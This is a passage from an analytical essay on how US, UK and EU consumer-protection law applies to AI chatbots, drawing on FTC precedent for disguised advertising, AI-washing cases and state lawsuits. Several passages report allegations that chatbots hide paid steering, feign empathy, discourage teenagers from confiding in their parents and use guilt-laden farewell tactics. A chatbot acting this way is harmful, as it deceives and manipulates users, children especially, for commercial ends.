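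The case is stronger for children. Kentucky quotes the American Psychological Association's warning that adolescents are "less likely than adults to question the accuracy and intent" of what a chatbot tells them. They may also struggle to tell simulated empathy from real understanding. This would support judging the design by what a reasonable adolescent would believe, at least if a court found that the app was aimed at adolescents. Kentucky's other evidence of confusion is reviews from Apple's App Store, which show that some people were confused but not how many.

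The October suits combine the two theories. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and of misleading consumers about safety. The title of Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* emphasizes safety. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it. That would be worrying even if the teenager understood that she was talking to software, so it fits the law of unfairness better than the law of deception. Florida seems to have anticipated this difficulty. It pleads that ChatGPT's false show of human emotion is both unconscionable and deceptive, so it need not rely on showing that consumers held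 a false belief.

Pennsylvania took a narrower route when it sued Character Technologies in May over a chatbot that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). The state accuses the company of letting the chatbot practise medicine without a licence. It can make that case without establishing how an average or vulnerable user understood the chatbot's manner.

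### What courts and the FTC have decided

None of these state suits seems to have reached a judgment on the merits, so their accounts of what the companies did remain allegations. The most relevant ruling so far came in a private suit that Megan Garcia brought against Character Technologies in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. A judge deciding whether claims can go ahead assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the design had deceived anyone. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

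The states may be hoping for a settlement too. Fortune reports that in August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. The agreement ended a trial over social media addiction and settled claims by nearly every state. A settlement like that can change a product faster than a judgment can, but it would leave open whether a friendly manner can be a false claim and whether a court should consider how a child would understand it.

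The FTC began its own inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, how they make money from engagement and what they tell users and parents. The FTC uses such orders to collect information, not to accuse anyone of breaking the law. The O'Melveny lawyers still described federal enforcement as "looming" in May 2026, and the inquiry does not seem to have produced a published report or a case since. The companies' answers could show how much they know about their users' ages and how many young users misunderstand what they are talking to. The states mostly have to infer both in their complaints.

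## How regulators have applied the deception test to AI and to disguised advertising

The state suits over chatbots would have judges apply a general ban on deception to products that legislators did not have in mind when they wrote it. Supporters think only this method can keep up with sellers, who change their techniques faster than anyone can amend a rule. Critics reply that a company can't tell beforehand what the ban covers, and that a practice may spread for years before a regulator brings a case against it. They prefer rules fixed in advance, such as the European ban on undisclosed paid rankings.

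American law uses both standards and rules. The Supreme Court has described the FTC's powers as flexible standards that take their meaning from "the myriad of cases from the field of business". Congress has added narrower rules in a few areas. In 1994 it required telemarketers to disclose promptly that they are calling to sell something, and it later outlawed commercial emails that falsify the sender or the subject. The FTC's own attempts to write rules have sometimes backfired. In 1978, as Fentonmiller recounts, it proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children. The Washington Post accused the agency of becoming "a great national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers.

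Disguised advertising is the best test of whether cases can establish a clear line, because the FTC has dealt with it for nearly sixty years and it closely resembles a paid recommendation from a chatbot.

### When the format makes the false claim

In 1967 the FTC considered a newspaper advertising column that read like a feature article about local restaurants, with details about the chef, the cocktails and whether diners could dance. The agency thought readers would take it for an impartial view, and suggested printing the word "ADVERTISEMENT" close by in type large enough to notice. It added that some advertisements copy a news article so exactly that even this label would not help.

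The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016), announced in December 2015, summarizes that opinion and the cases that followed. One of those cases also involved a bookseller, which posted people what looked like a book review torn from a magazine, with a ripped left edge, a byline and part of an unrelated article on the back. A handwritten-looking note, addressed to the recipient by first name, read "Try this. It works! J." In another case, an advertisement for a brand of sunglasses was presented as a television programme called "Consumer Challenge", which claimed to investigate whether the sunglasses were an innovation or a "consumer rip-off".

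The FTC's principle is that an advertisement can deceive people about its source even if everything in it about the product is true. The sunglasses may have been excellent, but the format led people to think they were listening to an investigator, whom they trust more than a seller. The argument that the woman buying for her father is wrong about what she is reading is very similar. The FTC's concern about online advertising is that sellers can match it to the surrounding content and so remove the signals people use to recognize it. The shopping chatbot can do this without a ripped edge, because a paid recommendation in the same voice as the unpaid ones matches them about as closely as possible.

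The statement also makes materiality easier to establish than it first seemed. Depending on the facts, the FTC presumes that a false claim of impartiality is material when an advertisement claims to give the views of experts or ordinary consumers. It also treats any false impression that an advertisement is an independent product review as material. If a chatbot's recommendation counts as either, the agency would not have to survey buyers about whether they would have acted differently. It is enough that people are likely to believe the advertiser's claims more readily, as the woman might with the chatbot's two lines about the author and the style, even if they would have made the same purchase anyway.

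Payment doesn't always matter, though. In 2005, FTC staff declined a consumer group's request for a rule that would put the word "ADVERTISEMENT" on the screen whenever a television programme included a paid product placement. If a character in a drama drinks a particular cola, nobody has claimed anything about the cola, so viewers have no claim to believe too readily. The staff thought they could deal with deceptive placements case by case. This is a good argument against a rule covering every payment, but a weak defence of the shopping chatbot, which named the book in answer to a question about what to buy.

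A label can prevent deception if it uses simple language and appears with the misleading content. Telling people after they have clicked is too late. The FTC judges a label by whether reasonable consumers recognize the advertisement as advertising. This resembles Willis's idea of judging disclosures by their results, except that the FTC doesn't require the company to test them.

### What people expect from a search engine

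FTC staff wrote in 2002, and the agency agreed in 2015, that consumers ordinarily expect search engine results to depend on relevance, judged by impartial criteria, and not on payment. Failing to disclose the payment clearly is therefore deceptive. The FTC made no exception for sellers who show that a paid result was as good as the others.

In June 2013, FTC staff updated their guidance on search advertising in letters to about two dozen search companies. The FTC asked specialized search services to set advertising apart from other results, or to tell users in some other way when payment had influenced the results. The staff also discussed voice assistants, which cannot use shading to mark an advertisement. According to eWeek, the staff said the principle would hold "regardless of the precise form search may take in the future".

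The staff wrote this nine years before ChatGPT appeared, but it applies almost unchanged to a chatbot that answers shopping questions. A rule drafted in 2002 about the shading behind sponsored links would be useless now. An operator could still argue that shoppers expect less impartiality from a shop's own assistant than from a search engine, but that argument is harder to make for a free-standing chatbot.

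But the FTC saw compliance with its 2002 guidance letter decline, according to The Next Web's *FTC tells search engines to better distinguish between search results and advertisements* (2013). The agency responded with another letter, which, like the first, only warned companies how it interprets the law.

### LeadClick and the fake news sites

The best example of a decided case is the Second Circuit's *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016). LeanSpa sold weight-loss and "colon-cleanse" products and hired LeadClick, which managed a network of websites that advertised other companies' goods. LeanSpa paid LeadClick typically $35 to $45 for each person who arrived from one of these sites and signed up for a trial, and LeadClick passed most of the money on to the site.

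Many of the sites imitated news outlets, with logos, photographs of supposed reporters, accounts of tests that no reporter had carried out, and comments from invented customers. An FTC investigator identified 24 sites that had each sent at least 1,000 people through the network, all of them fake news sites. In 2015 a district court ruled without a trial that the sites had deceived consumers.

On appeal, LeadClick did not dispute that the sites were deceptive but argued that it hadn't written them. The court held that a company is liable if it knows about the deception and either takes part directly or has the authority to control it. LeadClick had taken part and had that authority, since it recruited the sites, could approve or reject their pages, and suggested changes. When one site's owner became nervous and considered removing the reporter's picture, a LeadClick employee advised him to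 keep it and "just add advertorial". LeadClick had to give up the $11.9 million that LeanSpa had paid it.

This test would help decide who is responsible for the paid book. The chatbot's operator took the money and wrote the instructions, so it knew about the steering and controlled it. The publisher knew about the payment but perhaps not whether the operator disclosed it. The developer of the underlying model may have the authority under its terms of use to stop the practice, but it would not be liable until it knew about the deception.

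*LeadClick* is weaker support for the principle about formats, because the fake reporters also made false claims about the product. The court did not have to decide whether a fake news site that told the truth about a diet pill would be deceptive. The FTC challenged the format alone in the book review and sunglasses cases, but both companies settled, so no court tested the theory. Courts have upheld the related rule against salespeople who disguise why they are at the door, which suggests that they would uphold the principle about formats too.

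The case also took a long time. The sites were running in 2010 and 2011, and LeadClick closed in 2011. The FTC added the company to the lawsuit in 2012 and won the appeal in 2016. A chatbot's operator could have replaced its model many times in that period.

### Whether clearer labels help people recognize advertisements

FTC staff ran a small experiment in 2014 and 2015 to test whether better labels work. It used real search pages from Google and Bing, and pages from publishers such as *Time* and the *Chicago Tribune*. Some participants saw the advertisements roughly as they had appeared, while others saw nearly identical pages whose labels the staff had improved with clearer wording, larger type, borders and better placement. The researchers also tracked participants' eye movements. The FTC concluded that such changes can greatly increase the chance that people recognize an advertisement.

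Covington & Burling's *FTC Studies Effectiveness of Disclosures in Contexts of Search Engines* (2018) notes that the study had only 48 participants and that the researchers used their own judgement to decide whether someone had recognized an advertisement. The researchers also changed several things at once, so although the combined improvement was large and statistically significant, the study can't show whether the borders, the wording or something else caused it. Keller and Heckman's *FTC Issues Staff Report on Native Advertising* adds that a significant percentage of people still missed some of the advertisements with the better labels.

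The deception test should measure whether people recognize an advertisement, even though the shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' study mostly kept choosing sponsored books when those books were labeled. Applying the improvements to a chatbot is harder. A border works because it separates the advertisement from everything else on the page. If a payment has shaped the whole reply, including the dull descriptions of the rival books, the border would have to enclose all of it.

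### False claims about what AI products can do

The FTC's AI cases have mostly been simpler than its disguised advertising cases. The agency alleged that a company's product couldn't do what the company claimed, or that the company had no good evidence that it could. Lawyers call such claims "AI-washing". DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen AI-washing cases that the FTC filed between 2024 and late May 2026.

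The table draws on the FTC's announcements, ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*, and DiResta's *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026). The outcomes come from final or proposed settlements.

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" was an adequate substitute for a human one | It had not tested whether the chatbot worked at a lawyer's level | $193,000, a notice to past subscribers, and no such claims without evidence |
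| Evolv | Its scanners detected all weapons and ignored harmless items | They missed some weapons, including a seven-inch knife used in a school stabbing | Some schools could cancel their contracts, and no unsupported claims |
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | No accuracy claims without evidence, and emails to customers |
| CMG Media and two partners | Their AI tool targeted advertisements using conversations that smart devices overheard | It used no voice data, and they were reselling email lists | $930,000 in total |
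| FBA Machine | Online shops using its AI software would earn a substantial income | Buyers lost more than $15 million | A ban on selling business opportunities and a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Air AI | Buyers were likely to earn substantial income | The claims were unsupported, and so were its refund guarantees | A similar ban and an $18 million judgment |

In these cases the FTC could compare an advertised claim with the product. Independent testing suggested that Workado's 98% figure was badly wrong. The company also claimed to have built its detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that it had trained or adjusted the model to classify only academic writing.

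The DoNotPay case shows how the law can require a company to have evidence for its claims. The FTC alleged that the company had neither tested its legal chatbot against a lawyer's standard nor hired lawyers to check its quality. The agency did not need to establish how bad the legal advice was. In cases of steering, the same reasoning would apply to an operator that advertised "unbiased" recommendations without evidence, but not to one that only failed to disclose its payments, because it would have made no claim to support.

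The CMG case is the closest of these to hidden influence, although the companies were not actually listening in on consumers. They allegedly told advertisers that they could, deceiving the small businesses that paid for the service. DLA Piper notes that seven of the last eight AI-washing cases concerned claims made to other businesses. The agency's recent cases are therefore mostly about sales claims made to buyers of AI tools, and much less often about what chatbots say to users.

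None of the six companies in the table was found liable after a contested trial. DoNotPay, for example, settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The settlements show what the FTC was willing to allege and what the companies were willing to accept, but they are weaker evidence of what a judge would have decided.

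### Rytr and tools that other people misuse

Rytr sold a writing assistant that could, among other things, produce customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that subscribers could use it to generate any number of reviews of products they had never tried. The agency claimed both that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others and that offering the service was unfair. Rytr agreed to an order that barred it from offering any service for writing reviews.

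In December 2025, fifteen months after the complaint, the FTC set the order aside. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the agency to review earlier orders and set aside any that unduly burdened innovation. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order*, this was the first time the agency had acted on that instruction. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports that Rytr consented.

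The FTC reasoned that the complaint had left out the essential facts. According to DiResta, the complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had written deceptive marketing, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it knew or had reason to know its users would break the law. The FTC relied on a dissent by Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, who had objected to condemning a tool "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud".

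This position is reasonable and consistent with *LeadClick*, where the company knew what its network was doing. It also allows cases against suppliers. Five months later, the FTC used the same theory against CMG's two smaller partners, which had allegedly given CMG misleading marketing material to use on its customers. A developer that rents out a persuasive model is probably in Rytr's position. A supplier that gives bookshops a ready-made instruction to promote sponsored titles and never mention the sponsorship looks more like CMG's partners.

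The reversal matters more than the result for the dispute about method. An order binds only the company that agreed to it, and a new majority at the FTC withdrew this one when it was little more than a year old. Anyone who had treated the original settlement as a guide to the law would have been misled. A formal rule can change too, but an agency normally has to go through a public process to repeal it.

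### DeepSeek and the warning about mistakes

In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a case under consumer law against the Chinese company DeepSeek, alleging that it did not warn users clearly and immediately enough that its chatbot could produce false or invented information. DeepSeek offered to make its warnings clearer and easier to find. By January 2026 the authority had made those commitments binding and closed the case without finding a breach.

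The authority could pursue DeepSeek without a false claim like Workado's because, under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, leaving out material information can be enough. Someone who doesn't know that a chatbot invents things may well rely on it for a decision they would otherwise have checked. The case is therefore a useful but limited precedent for reliability warnings. DeepSeek's commitments don't bind its rivals, and the authority did not rule on whether the old warnings broke the law, so other companies can't tell from the outcome how poor a warning has to be before it is unlawful.

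The case did not address whose aims the chatbot served. An operator could copy DeepSeek's improved warnings word for word and keep recommending the paid book.

### The "Luring Test" and the missing steering case

FTC staff addressed steering directly in 2023. In *The Luring Test*, a post for the agency's business blog, Atleson warned companies about chatbots that use "unearned human trust". He wrote that people trust chatbots too much because they tend to regard machines as neutral, and because chatbots that use personal pronouns and emojis can seem to understand them and be on their side. He was concerned that companies might use this trust to steer people, "deliberately or not", into harmful decisions about matters such as money, health or housing.

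Atleson wrote that a chatbot's output should distinguish paid content from unpaid content, and that "people should know if an AI product's response is steering them" to a product because of a commercial relationship. He also wrote that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it causes people to act against their own goals. That would cover some of the farewell tactics in companion apps, at least when a user has said she wants to leave.

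Atleson wrote the post as a member of FTC staff, and it never bound the agency or a court. A company could be found to violate only the law he was interpreting, not the post itself. The FTC's closest thing to a current position on steering is its 2026 proposal, which would carry more weight than the post if the commissioners adopted it but is mostly about ideology.

No FTC case appears to have followed in which the agency accused a company of secretly influencing users through a chatbot's replies. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, mention one more settlement, with a company called IntelliVision, but it concerned claims about the accuracy of facial recognition software. Together with Rytr and the six matters in the table, that makes eight:

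- Seven concerned false or unsupported claims about what an AI product could do or earn.
- One, Rytr, concerned a tool that others might misuse, and the FTC has since withdrawn it.
- None concerned hidden steering, and none produced a judgment after a contest.

The other public actions are at an earlier stage. The state suits, some of which challenge how chatbots talk to people, are still unproven. In October 2026, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported a new federal investigation, but subpoenas only demand information, and these seem to be about safety rather than persuasion.

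The gap may exist partly because a hidden payment is much harder to detect from outside than an inaccurate text detector. Policy may also have contributed, since the AI Action Plan directed the FTC not to base investigations on theories that unduly burden innovation, and a steering case would need a fairly new theory. DiResta sees no conflict between the plan and the 2026 proposal, because both direct the agency to target deception rather than restrict tools for their own sake. Jindia and colleagues think the proposal abandons the narrow approach of the earlier cases. It would take the agency further into how companies design their products.

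### Advice for businesses in Britain and the European Union

Businesses in Britain and the European Union have also had warnings about steering customers, mostly through general consumer law. Osborne Clarke's *Generative AI-powered chatbots* (2023), a law firm's guide, advises that a business is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. A prominent disclaimer makes customers less likely to be misled but doesn't remove that responsibility. The firm also warns that guilt-inducing language can make a sales practice unlawfully aggressive, and suggests blocking emotionally charged wording and watching for conversations with vulnerable people.

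The same reasoning should apply to AI agents. If a bookshop is responsible for a chatbot that describes a book misleadingly, it would be odd to excuse the shop because the software also placed the order. But an agent may act for the customer, the shop or a third company, and responsibility is harder to assign when the customer chose the agent. Fixed rules for agents are coming sooner than cases. The European Commission already wants agents to disclose whom they act for, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would add duties for software that concludes contracts.

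### What a rule would add

One of the better arguments for a formal FTC rule is that companies that knowingly break one can face civil penalties for a first offence. When a complaint alleges only a breach of the FTC Act, the agency can't directly ask a court to compensate customers. DLA Piper explains that in the CMG case, without a settlement, the FTC would have had to win a final order in its own proceedings and then bring a second case in federal court. Without such a rule, an operator that hides payments for the first time therefore risks little more than an order to stop.

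A rule on paid recommendations would also be fairly easy to write. It would require operators to make clear when a reply depended at least partly on payment. The FTC has taken much the same position on restaurant columns, book reviews and search results, and the 2013 letter to specialized search services already contains most of the wording. The product-placement example suggests one exception, for payments that come with no claim about the product.

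Regulators are much less ready to write a rule for other kinds of steering. They have no decided cases about chatbots that prolong conversations, flatter users or favor one side of an argument, so they would have to guess which of these practices mislead people and which people already expect. Deciding individual cases would be a better way to find out, but someone has to bring them. So far the FTC has gathered information about companion chatbots and proposed a policy, while the states have filed most of the lawsuits.

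Case-by-case enforcement can be stronger than it is in the United States. When Osborne Clarke wrote its guide, Parliament was considering a bill to let Britain's Competition and Markets Authority fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. The bill passed in 2024, and since April 2025 the authority has been able to fine a company for misleading customers without first winning a case in court. It doesn't need a special rule about chatbots to do so.
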